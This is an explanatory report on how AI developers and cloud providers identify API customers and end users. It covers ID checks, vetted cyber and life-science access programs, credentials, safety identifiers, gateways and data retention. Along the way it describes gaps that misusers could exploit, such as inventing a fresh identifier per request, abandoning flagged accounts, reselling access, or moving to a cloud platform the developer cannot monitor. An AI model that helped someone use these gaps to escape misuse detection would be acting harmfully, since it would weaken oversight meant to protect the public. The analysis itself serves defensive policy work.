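Customers must also describe their activities or how they intend to use OpenAI's services. This brings back part of the review that OpenAI abandoned in 2022, but OpenAI can now compare the description with an official record of the business. For example, a reviewer can at least ask why a company registered as a bakery wants access to a biology model.

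Unlike the rules for US banks, OpenAI's list of required information doesn't mention a company's owners. OpenAI could ask about them during its risk screening, but a customer can meet the published requirements without disclosing them.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic introduced its ID check a year after OpenAI. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* described "a few use cases" in which a customer might have to photograph a physical government ID and take a live selfie. Anthropic might ask for these when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses Persona, which holds the images.

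Anthropic's spokespeople described a narrower use of the checks. In April, one said that they applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. News of a revised privacy policy raised more questions in June. Under the policy, in force from July 8, Anthropic may ask for an ID scan, a selfie and a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can use to compare faces. Spokesperson Michael Aciman said that this concerned a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

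The help page had barely changed in the meantime. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) compares two copies, which differ mainly in their instructions for appeals. Both list access to certain capabilities as a reason for a check, which would allow a wider scheme than the one the spokespeople described.

These news reports are about people who use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and don't establish that any API customer had to show an ID. A later version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* adds a check for organizations, which must provide their legal name, address and business registration number. The person applying on the organization's behalf also needs a government ID and may have to take a selfie. A typical chatbot subscriber doesn't have a business registration number, so this check is presumably for business customers, who may include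 API customers. Unlike OpenAI's guides, the page doesn't tie the check to a named model or API feature.

Persona also provides age verification for ChatGPT, but OpenAI treats age checks separately from organization verification. A founder who proves her age in ChatGPT has not verified the tutoring firm's API organization.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When customers may have to verify | Before using certain products, models or features | Before using certain capabilities, or during integrity and compliance checks |
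| Check on a person | Physical ID, with a selfie on request | Physical ID, with a selfie on request |
| Check on a business | Legal name, address and activities, with a registration or tax number on request | Legal name, address and registration number |
| Person applying for the business | Proof of authority on request | Physical ID, with a selfie on request |
| Published limit per person | One account or organization | None |

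The timing of a check affects whose names the company collects. OpenAI usually checks customers before giving them a restricted feature, so it may already have a name when misuse is discovered. If Anthropic mostly checks customers after flagging their accounts, someone who is misusing Claude can abandon the account without showing an ID, while someone flagged by mistake has a good reason to comply. The people who verify are then more likely to be innocent than flagged customers in general. The check can still stop abuse, because a customer who doesn't verify loses the account, but it won't do much to identify the abusers.

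### How other companies compare

Google's published conditions for moving up its usage tiers don't include showing an ID. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5 streaming, several developers on its forum said they would rather use Google's or Anthropic's models than go through Persona. It has since become less certain that switching to Anthropic would avoid an identity check. The developers' remarks about Google show what they expected, and are weak evidence of how Google treats accounts it suspects of fraud.

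Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. Litan told IT Brew that OpenAI's check focuses on verifying an organization, not each user, while Microsoft's Entra ID connects to the systems that large companies use to manage employee logins. If the tutoring firm used such a system properly, its records could show which employee logged in on a particular day. But those records would be reliable only if the firm had identified its employees correctly, and a shared API key could still hide who sent a request.

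A one-time ID check and a login system therefore complement each other. The ID check gives the model developer some outside evidence of one person's identity. The login system can distinguish between people in the same firm every time they log in, but it may not give the developer outside evidence of their identities.

### How errors add up

A remote ID check can wrongly reject an honest applicant or accept an impostor. The document check and the face check each have different error rates. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page lists any, so the rates in the following example are invented.

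Suppose the document check wrongly rejects 3% of honest applicants and the face check wrongly rejects 2% of those who remain. Then 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95.1%, of honest applicants pass both checks, and about 4.9% are rejected. Suppose also that the face check wrongly accepts 1% of impostors who use someone else's genuine ID. The document check may not flag these impostors, because the ID is real, so only the face check can catch them. If OpenAI doesn't request a selfie, that protection is missing.

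If 10,000 people apply and 100 are impostors of this kind, the system rejects 99 of the impostors and about 489 honest people. More than four-fifths of the rejected applicants are honest, so at these rates a failure is poor evidence of fraud. The system accepts about 9,411 honest people and one impostor, which makes a pass good evidence that the applicant owns the ID.

Anthropic allows several attempts because many failures are due to bad lighting or a blurry photo. If attempts were independent, allowing three would reduce the number of honest people who fail from 489 to about one, but increase the expected number of successful impostors from one to about three. Attempts aren't independent, because problems such as a worn license persist from one attempt to the next, so retries help honest applicants less than this calculation suggests.

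A person may also no longer look like their ID photo. One OpenAI customer believed that Persona had rejected his ID because he had aged over twelve years. Support staff replied that OpenAI had since approved his organization. If he was right, this was a face-matching error. But OpenAI's integrity flags could produce the same message, so a list of failed checks doesn't show how often the face comparison is wrong.

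Even a perfect ID check can't determine whether the person it identifies controls the account. Someone could verify an account with her own passport and then let another person use it. The check would identify her correctly, since the passport is genuine and her face matches it.

### What a pass shows about the tutoring firm

Suppose one of the tutoring firm's four founders opened the account, another runs the server, a third is the main shareholder, and the fourth handles the paperwork. The fourth founder photographs her passport, takes a selfie and passes OpenAI's identity check.

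OpenAI now has good evidence that a woman with that passport completed the check for the firm's account on that day. It has the name and date of birth from an official document, which is much more reliable than a name typed at signup. The check normally starts from inside the account, so she or a colleague probably had access to it.

The check doesn't show that the person who verified runs the firm. In 2025, OpenAI's support staff suggested that customers whose ID was blocked ask another eligible owner to verify. "Owner" is a role in the account and doesn't mean that the person owns shares in the firm. The founders might have chosen someone because she was the only one with an unexpired passport at hand.

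Verification also doesn't show that she sends the requests. Once she passes, the organization is verified and can get access to a restricted model within about 15 minutes. Her colleague's server can then use that model without anyone checking his ID. A thief who steals the server's key may be able to use the model too. Litan raised a similar problem with hijacked logins, and recommended looking for unusual behavior as well as checking accounts. For example, if an app that teaches fractions in English suddenly started producing scam messages in Portuguese, that would be suspicious regardless of who had verified the organization.

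The link to her also weakens over time. If she leaves the firm in March and the scam messages start in November, the passport record is still accurate, but she may know nothing about the messages. OpenAI's published rules don't require the firm to verify again when she leaves.

Her name still helps an investigator, who can find her and ask who else had access to the account. She might name the colleague who runs the server, and his logs might show a break-in. Investigators therefore have good reason to treat the verified person as a witness first. If they assume that the only verified person wrote the messages, a stronger ID check could make them more confident in a wrong conclusion.

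A business check would give investigators another way to find the people behind an account. If the firm's legal name and registration number match an official register, investigators can look up its directors and registered address there, and these records can remain available after a founder leaves. The match alone doesn't prove that the account belongs to the firm, because in many countries anyone can look up a company's registration details. Connecting a founder to the firm requires proof that she has authority to act for it, which OpenAI asks for only in some cases.

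With an ID check, a register match and proof of authority, OpenAI could link the account to a real company and to a person entitled to represent it on the day of the check. It still wouldn't know which founder sent a particular request, or whether the text came from a founder, a pupil or a thief.

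## What do vetted-access programs add?

A model developer that checks only the founder's ID learns nothing about the tutoring firm's other staff or why they want a particular model. Anthropic and OpenAI also run vetted-access programs for customers who want help with work that could do serious harm if misused. Applicants describe their work, often prove that they do it, and accept limits on who can use the model.

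Most of these programs concern cybersecurity, where the skills that help a company find a flaw in its server also help a criminal break in. Anthropic's ordinary models therefore block most such work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). On October 6, 2026, the company merged two earlier schemes into a new Cyber Verification Program. One of them, Project Glasswing, had given organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models for cyber work. The program has three tiers:

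| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers | Organizations | 25 |

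### Evidence and promises

Every applicant goes through Anthropic's identity check, and organizations also go through the business check. Beyond these checks, Defense Access only requires applicants to describe their security work, accept the terms, and formally state that certain security controls are in place. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. This tier adds little evidence about the customer, though an investigator can later compare the description with what the customer did.

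Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the proof each type of applicant needs for Red Team Access. An established testing firm needs one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such an item needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company with its own red team (employees who attack its systems to test them) must prove that it runs a security program and that the team is qualified.

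Anthropic prefers links to registries that it can check itself. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Requiring this evidence makes it much harder for a banned customer to return under a new identity. A banned customer can get a new phone number for very little, but a banned testing firm would need another company with a year of history and two certified testers, or a credential in the new company's name. Someone could still buy an old company or forge a client reference.

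Many of the other requirements rest on the applicant's word:

| Requirement | Tiers | How Anthropic knows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the applicant and organization | All | Photo ID and business details |
| Record of security work | Red Team | Documents and public registries |
| User limit | Red Team, Specialized | Count of users in the account |
| API keys that expire within seven days, or no keys | All | Attestation, plus settings in Anthropic's Console |
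| Company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks on staff | Red Team, Specialized | Attestation |
| Single sign-on, malware protection on managed devices | Specialized | Attestation |
| Advance permission for each test | In-house and government red teams | Applicant's confirmation |

Anthropic can observe activity in its own system, such as the number of users, but depends on the customer for what happens in the customer's offices, including background checks. These checks are the main requirement that concerns the identity of ordinary team members. Anthropic requires a photo ID only from the person who applies on the organization's behalf.

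To get Specialized Access, an organization must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what it can't do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic and the US government vet each member together, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Officials may have records about a company that Anthropic can't get, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its published rules what the officials check. Members of Glasswing moved into this tier without a new approval for current models, so confidence in them depends partly on how well Anthropic first vetted them.

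### How seats and short-lived credentials narrow the search

Suppose the tutoring firm hires a testing firm to try to break into its servers. The testing firm has 400 employees, 40 of whom are on its red team, and it has Red Team Access. Anthropic then discovers that someone has used this access to attack a hospital.

If Anthropic had checked only one person's ID, the attacker could be any of the 400 employees, or anyone outside the firm with a copy of its API key. The seat limit reduces the number of employees who should have access. An administrator has to assign the program to a workspace other than the default one and add only the people who need it. Every administrator also takes up a seat. If the firm exceeds 75 seats, all its workspaces lose access to the program until it is back within the limit.

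The firm can add people later without a new application, but only from the team named in the original one. That rule is harder to enforce than the limit itself, because an in-house team gives Anthropic its name, lead and approximate size, but not a list of its members. Anthropic could notice if a team of 40 used 75 seats, but it might not notice if someone outside the team, such as an accountant, used one.

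The seat limit doesn't help much if other people can send requests with a copied key, so it needs a rule about credentials. Applicants for every tier attest that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. The Console is stricter for the upper two tiers and keeps a workspace inactive until the customer turns off API keys. In the Defense tier, the Console accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it won't accept API keys at all.

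An expiry date limits how many people could have a working copy of a key. If two testers left the firm every month and the key never changed, 24 former testers might have a working copy after a year. If the key expired after seven days, only testers who had left in the past week could have one, on average fewer than one person. A thief who found the key in an old file could also use it only if it had been issued in the past week.

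Customers who turn off API keys can use Workload Identity Federation, which replaces permanent keys with short-lived credentials that have a limited scope, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). The testing firm's software gets a signed token from the firm's identity provider, the system that verifies the identity of its users and programs. The software exchanges this token with Anthropic for a temporary one, which it attaches to its requests. A thief who copies the temporary token can use it only briefly. To keep sending requests, the thief needs continuing access to the firm's systems, which gives the firm more chances to notice the intrusion.

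The temporary token identifies software, though. *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key*, a developer's article, warns that this is "workload identity, not user delegation". If the 40 testers send their requests through one shared tool, Anthropic can trace the attack to the tool, but only the firm's own logs can show which tester was using it. Testers can also sign in to Anthropic interactively, which should connect their requests to individual accounts.

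Anthropic can therefore narrow its search from 400 employees and an unknown number of outsiders to about 40 listed users and anyone who broke into the firm's systems. Anthropic may have checked the ID of only one listed user, so it still needs the firm's help to find the right person.

These restrictions don't yet cover every member. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, customers from the earlier schemes keep their access to older models under the old terms, including the old security requirements.

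### Outside customers and cloud accounts

By default, members can use the program only for their own organization's security. The testing firm needs a separate approval to use Claude on the tutoring firm's servers, and another for each additional service or product it offers. The firm must explain who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application.

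Anthropic approves managed services, in which the testing firm's staff use the model and send the tutoring firm only a finished report they have reviewed. It also accepts applications for some defensive products if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. The only end users of an approved managed service are therefore the member's own staff, whereas thousands of unknown pupils can supply the text that reaches the model through an ordinary API account.

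Anthropic also considers whom the work is ultimately for. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

A member that buys Claude through a cloud platform must link its cloud account to the Anthropic organization that passed the checks. On Google Cloud, for example, someone with administrative access runs a command that Anthropic supplies. This proves control of the cloud account and gives Anthropic its own record of which verified organization the account belongs to.

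### OpenAI's narrower approvals

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it also calls Daybreak. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the program began in February 2026 with automated ID checks, and by April OpenAI was adding tiers for people who could also show that they were cybersecurity defenders. It now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks. Only organizations can apply for Red.

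OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. The specialized model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. A criminal who wants this kind of help therefore gains little from passing the easier check for Daybreak Blue.

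Anthropic limits the number of people, while OpenAI limits where and how a customer can use its approval. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a Blue approval applies only to the authorized person or service, the workspace or API organization and project, the model, and the product. An organization must pass a business check by Persona, then OpenAI's own review. An owner of the API organization then turns on access for a particular project, and only that project's keys can use it. If the testing firm keeps its red team in a separate project, OpenAI can trace a restricted request to that project, not just to the firm.

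GPT-6 Cyber, a more capable model, requires a further approval. By default, API customers must also give OpenAI an IP allowlist, the internet addresses from which it will accept their requests, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A thief with a copied key would also have to send requests through one of the firm's approved addresses. Anthropic's rules instead limit how long a stolen credential works. But if all 40 testers connect through the same office network, they share an address, so OpenAI can't use the allowlist to tell them apart.

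OpenAI is stricter with individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue. Before starting the ID check, they must secure their account with a physical security key, a small device that contains a login secret nobody can copy off it. When the user registers the key, OpenAI checks signed information from the device about its model. Users lose approval if their account no longer has a qualifying device, and they need another ID check to get approval back.

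Unlike a one-time ID check, a hardware key makes it more likely that the same person still controls the account months later. It isn't proof, because the owner can lend the key to someone, and the account can also have a second login method, such as a passkey (a login secret stored on a phone or computer) that syncs between devices.

Vetting can go wrong too. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process for verifying individuals, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It hasn't said what the fault was or how many accounts it affected.

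Daybreak members can't use their access to serve outside customers. OpenAI directs companies that want to do this to a separate partner program. OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors in August 2026, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*.

### Access for life scientists

OpenAI also loosens its safeguards for some biologists, but relies more on their institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They request an application through their account representative, so OpenAI has a known contact at the institution before it reviews the application. It considers the institution's biosafety and security controls as well as the planned research.

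According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a separate program for biology research requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation, and authority to apply for their organization. Applicants also promise by contract that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Giving false information on the form is a material breach of contract.

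After someone applies to use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized life-science model, the company checks a government ID and basic business information. Institutions must limit access to people with an approved need, according to OpenAI's *Request access*.

These promises mainly make the institution accountable to OpenAI. They give OpenAI someone to call about a request and grounds to act against the institution if the answer is unsatisfactory, but they don't show which researcher sent the request. How quickly OpenAI could find the researcher would depend on how well the institution controls its logins.

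### How many customers the programs cover

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published the share of its customers in these programs. The closest figure is for Glasswing, which started with about 50 partners and added about 150 organizations in June 2026, as CyberScoop reported. If each of the 200 filled 25 seats in the Specialized tier, 5,000 people would have access, which is fewer than the number of developers using GPT-3 in 2021. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue could be much larger because they accept individuals.

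The programs are most useful to investigators when an attack depended on help that ordinary customers can't get, because the developer can start with a list of approved organizations. However, the attacker may have tricked an ordinary model into helping or used another company's model. Someone who wants a model to write scam messages has no reason to apply, and will appear in the records only as an ordinary customer.

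## Can the model developer see its customers' end users?

Suppose a tutoring firm with 5,000 pupils has passed every identity check OpenAI offers. OpenAI has the company's registered name and one founder's passport details, but it doesn't know who the pupils are. Their questions all arrive under the firm's API key, and one "pupil" could be an adult who signed up under a made-up name to ask about nerve agents. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers mark which end user a request comes from, but this is optional, and the developer can't easily tell whether the marks are accurate.

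### How a safety identifier works

OpenAI's safety identifier is a code that the customer's server adds to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes it as a stable way to trace activity back to an individual end user, and tells customers to create it by hashing a username or email address. Hashing turns text into a string of random-looking characters. The same text always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the string. OpenAI can therefore see that forty questions came from the same user without seeing the user's email address.

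Hashing the pupil's address does not fully hide it, because anyone who already has the address can hash it and look for a match. If another app hashes the same address with the same function, it sends OpenAI the same code, so OpenAI could in principle recognize her in both apps. The firm can prevent this by adding a secret value to the address before hashing it.

The safety identifier replaces an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI recommends it for products where individuals interact with a model, but doesn't require it. If visitors can try the app without logging in, the firm running it can send a session ID instead, so a visitor who starts a new session looks like a new person to OpenAI.

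The identifier also doesn't carry over from one OpenAI API to another. If the firm adds a picture generator but sends identifiers only with pupils' text questions, OpenAI receives the picture requests without them. In live voice sessions, a pupil's browser may connect directly to OpenAI. The firm's server then sets the identifier when it requests a temporary credential for the session, so the browser can't set it.

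Even when the firm does all this correctly, the code identifies a login rather than a person, so thirty pupils in a class who share a login will all have the same code.

### From a warning to a suspension

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced automated checks for requests that seek hazardous information. If an organization repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organization loses access to GPT-5.

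Safety identifiers give OpenAI milder options. It can delay a suspicious user's streamed answer, check the complete text, and release it only if it passes. In high-confidence cases, it blocks the identifier, and every later GPT-5 request that uses it returns an error. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an identifier. If it blocks an innocent user, the customer could give that user a new identifier, but OpenAI couldn't distinguish them from a guilty user coming back.

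OpenAI may restrict or block end-user identifiers for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. For its most capable cyber models, it describes a similar measure that lasts seven days. If a customer sends identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the customer's entire organization may lose access. Customers can appeal if they need access back sooner. Neither procedure covers scam messages, though OpenAI may change its criteria, and a customer can still lose its whole account for repeated policy violations.

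Losing the whole account can hurt a business that did nothing wrong. In the forum post *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company said it used the API only for three small demos on its website and suspected that someone had stolen a key. If so, safety identifiers might not have saved the account, because a thief who sends requests directly to OpenAI can leave the identifier out or make one up.

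### Why customers might send identifiers, and why some won't

The threat of suspension gives owners of large apps a strong reason to use identifiers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each end user has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of doing something OpenAI would block them for. Among 5,000 pupils, the chance that at least one will is about 39% in a month and over 99% in a year. For an app with 50 users, the chance is only about 6% in a year, so its owner may not bother with identifiers.

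A customer who is the abuser has the opposite incentive. It could invent a new identifier for every request, so its account would seem to have thousands of users who each made one request. OpenAI can still add up the requests from the account, which is one reason it needs the power to suspend a whole organization.

Identifiers also do little to keep blocked users from returning. OpenAI tells customers that its blocks are effective only if the customers have controls to stop those users from opening new accounts. On its own products, OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. It can't do this for the tutoring app because it doesn't have the pupils' email addresses, payment cards or devices to compare.

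Under the heading "Know your customer", OpenAI advises customers to make users register and log in. It suggests linking the login to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. A firm that asked every user for an ID would know more about them than OpenAI knows about many of its own API customers. Few tutoring apps would ask for one, and doing so could create privacy problems for an app used by children.

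### Anthropic's user ID

Anthropic's equivalent is `user_id`, an optional field in a request's metadata. Anthropic tells customers to use a random ID, a hash or another opaque code, and to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. Anthropic may use the code to help detect abuse.

In its description of the field, Anthropic doesn't offer to block one user without blocking the rest of the customer's account. Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models, describes that benefit for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in its guide *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. OpenAI's published rules support Vercel's description, but for Anthropic, a customer would be relying on a third party's account of how enforcement works.

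### The same misuse with and without identifiers

Suppose someone uses a pupil's login to ask an OpenAI model, over several days, how to make a nerve agent.

Without identifiers, OpenAI sees a few alarming requests among many about fractions, all from the tutoring firm. It can refuse the alarming ones and warn the firm, which has to find the pupil in its own logs. This is easy if OpenAI tells the firm which requests caused the problem and the firm saved the request ID that OpenAI returned with each answer. If the firm can't find the pupil and the requests continue, all 5,000 pupils may lose access to the app.

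If requests carry identifiers, OpenAI can see that they share the same code and block it. The firm can't reverse the hash, but it can find the user by hashing all 5,000 usernames and checking which one matches.

| | Without identifiers | With identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom OpenAI can block | The whole firm | One pupil's code, or the whole firm |
| Whom OpenAI can name | The firm and the founder it verified | The firm and the founder it verified |
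| How the firm finds the login | Searches its logs for the requests | Matches the code to a username |
| Who can name the pupil | The firm, if it has a real name | The firm, if it has a real name |
| Who can stop the pupil from returning | The firm | The firm |

The identifier makes the search faster and the punishment fairer, but it doesn't provide the user's name. If a school gave the firm a class list with one login per pupil, the firm can probably name the pupil the login belongs to, and a blocked pupil can't easily get another login. If anyone can sign up with a webmail address, the firm may find only that address, and the user can return with a new identifier within minutes.

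Police who started with OpenAI's records would have to identify the firm first, then use its login records to identify the pupil.

### Buying a model through a cloud platform

Many companies buy model access from the cloud provider that already hosts their software. The provider may then know more about the customer than the model developer does.

Amazon Bedrock is a model service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, a Bedrock customer needs an AWS account, and buying models through AWS's marketplace requires a valid payment method. Anthropic also requires first-time customers to submit a form giving their company's name, website and industry, the intended use, and whether the users will be inside or outside the company. A student without a company can give a GitHub profile. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits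 the form, so apparently nobody reviews the answers first. In NIST's terms, the answers are claimed details. One form can cover every account in an AWS organization, and customers who use the newer of Bedrock's two access points don't have to submit the form.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that its technology on Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI doesn't give it access to customers' inputs or outputs there, except for models it designates as "Covered Models". Under older Bedrock terms, Anthropic received usage figures for each customer and alerts when someone submitted harmful content, but not the content itself.

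AWS looks for abuse instead. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks, email the account holder with questions, and suspend customers who break the rules or don't reply. These checks also cover OpenAI's models on Bedrock. If the tutoring firm used Bedrock, the warning about the nerve agent questions would come from AWS, and Anthropic or OpenAI might never learn the firm's name. A group that Anthropic bans from its own API could also move to Bedrock, where Anthropic can't search the traffic for familiar patterns.

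The exception for Covered Models briefly mattered in June 2026. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days of storage and possible human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Some European customers objected. The models were on Bedrock for three days before Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw them, citing a US export control directive.

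AWS has since taken over the human review and, according to its *Data retention*, doesn't currently share customers' content with any model developer. The old sharing setting still exists but no longer causes any sharing. Anthropic's terms still allow it to keep and review traffic that reaches Covered Models through a cloud platform, so the arrangement could change again without a new contract.

Customers who use Claude on Google Cloud pay Google, which hosts and manages the service, and Anthropic has no general access to their content. For Gemini models sold there, Google is both the cloud provider and the model developer.

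Microsoft Foundry divides the work differently. According to Microsoft, customers can sign in through Entra ID and manage access with their existing Microsoft controls, but Anthropic runs the model and processes the requests. Microsoft also shares customers' contact information and transaction details with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported that automated safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team even when a customer chooses the option hosted in Microsoft's cloud. So Anthropic has a contact for the tutoring firm and may be able to read a suspicious request, but it doesn't have the pupils' names.

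AWS also offers a service that works more like Foundry. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS handles login and billing for it, while Anthropic runs it and processes the content. New customers give Anthropic an owner's email address and the organization's name, type, country and intended use. They can raise their rate limits only by contacting an Anthropic representative, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*.

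| How the firm buys Claude | Who handles billing | Who runs the model | What Anthropic receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | Anthropic | Anthropic | Account details and content |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic | Organization details and content |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic | Contact and transaction details, and content |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Presumably the first-use form, where required; no content at present |
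| Google Cloud | Google | Google | No content, unless the Covered Models exception applies |

A developer can also lose track of a customer that switches to a different access route. Signing up for Claude Platform on AWS always creates a new Anthropic organization, and an existing one can't be converted. A firm that switches looks like a new customer unless Anthropic notices that the owner's email address or company name is the same.

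Anthropic is also developing a scheme that would leave more of the investigation to large customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that scan a customer's recent traffic for serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any alerts directly to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review them. This makes sense if the culprit is one employee among thousands, because the employer has the login records and a reason to use them. It would be much less useful if the people who received the alerts were involved in the misuse.

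### Sending requests through a gateway

A gateway gives customers one connection to models from many developers. If the tutoring firm uses OpenRouter, for example, OpenRouter forwards the firm's requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or another company that runs the chosen model. When the gateway uses its own account with the developer, the developer's direct API customer is the gateway rather than the firm.

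OpenRouter lets the firm attach a code for each pupil. When the company running the model requires a user identity, OpenRouter combines the pupil's code with other information into a new hash and never forwards the code itself. If OpenAI blocks that hash, finding the pupil takes an extra step, because OpenRouter has to match the hash to the firm's account and the pupil's code before the firm can match the code to a login.

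If the tutoring firm doesn't send any code, all its pupils share one identity that stands for the firm's OpenRouter account. A block triggered by one pupil can then cut off all of them. The developer can still distinguish the firm from OpenRouter's other customers, though it may not know the firm's name.

OpenRouter lets organizations register their users' codes and deactivate those codes later. Deactivating a code only changes the user's listing, and requests with that code still go through, so a firm that wants to ban a user has to do so in its own app.

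Vercel passes the firm's code to OpenAI and Meta as `safety_identifier` and to Anthropic as `user_id`. It doesn't list Google's Gemini models as recipients. It relies on customers to hash usernames and email addresses before sending them. Vercel allows codes of up to 64 characters and shortens longer ones sent through one of its request formats, while OpenAI allows up to 128 characters for image requests. A firm that sent 128-character codes to OpenAI both directly and through Vercel could therefore give one pupil two identities there.

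If one developer's model isn't available, Vercel can send the pupil's request to another developer under the same pseudonym. Several developers may then have records of the pupil under that pseudonym, which would make it easier for them to compare records. But Anthropic doesn't have to refuse a pupil whom OpenAI has blocked.

A customer can also combine a gateway with a cloud platform. Vercel can route a Claude request through Bedrock with the pupil's code in Anthropic's field. But AWS runs the model on Bedrock and doesn't share content with Anthropic, so Anthropic may never see the code.

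For models that require organization verification, OpenAI can require the firm to verify if the gateway uses the firm's own OpenAI key, because the request then counts as the firm's. If the gateway uses its own key, OpenAI has verified the gateway but may have no verified record of the firm. Neither OpenRouter's nor Vercel's guide to user identifiers requires the firm to use its own key.

### What the contracts require

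Developers' contracts let a customer, such as a tutoring firm, build a model into its app but restrict selling access to the model itself. OpenAI's 2023 business terms let customers offer applications built on its API to end users, but banned buying, selling or transferring API keys. The May 2025 version of its services agreement prohibits customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. Anthropic bans resale of its services "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". Some customers resell access anyway, and each one's buyers appear in the developer's records as a single customer.

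The line between embedding a model in a product and reselling access to it isn't always clear. An app that teaches fractions is plainly its own product, but an app that passes any question to the model and returns the answer unchanged gives its users almost the same thing as an API account, except that the model developer has no direct relationship with them.

The contracts make the customer responsible for what end users do. Under OpenAI's agreement, the firm is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what pupils do through the app. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, also require customers to ensure that end users use the API only in line with its documentation. That documentation only recommends safety identifiers, so this clause doesn't seem to make them mandatory. Customers who buy Claude through a cloud platform must follow the platform's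 policies as well as Anthropic's.

A tutoring firm can be responsible for its pupils' actions without having a duty to know who they are. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms came closer to imposing that duty. It required customers to make reasonable efforts to get end users to follow Anthropic's rules, and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. Under such a clause, Anthropic could ask the tutoring firm who was behind a suspicious login. But if the firm lets pupils register with a nickname and a webmail address, it could cooperate fully and still be unable to identify the pupil.

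## How long do the records last, and who can obtain them?

Suppose a victim gives the police a scam message, and the police ask OpenAI which customer's account produced it. OpenAI has verified the names of many customers, including one of the tutoring firm's founders. To identify the account, it has to find the message in its logs, which it may have already deleted.

An investigation is easier if the police already suspect a particular firm. Usage records may show how busy the firm's account was on the night of the scam, even after the text has been deleted. This is only circumstantial evidence, because a burst of 4,000 requests on a Sunday night could be scam messages or legitimate homework help.

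### What each company keeps

An investigator might want five kinds of record: account details, payment records, request metadata (such as the time of a request and the number of tokens), the content of prompts and answers, and abuse flags (the results of automated checks for misuse). OpenAI calls account, billing and usage data "system data" and treats it separately from content. The retention guides of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give fixed deletion dates for content but not for account and billing records.

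The retention periods below come from OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* (for the Gemini API), and Google's separate rules for most Gemini models on Google Cloud.

| | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged content | Abuse scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | Up to 30 days, with the same exceptions |
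| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years |
| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | No separate period |
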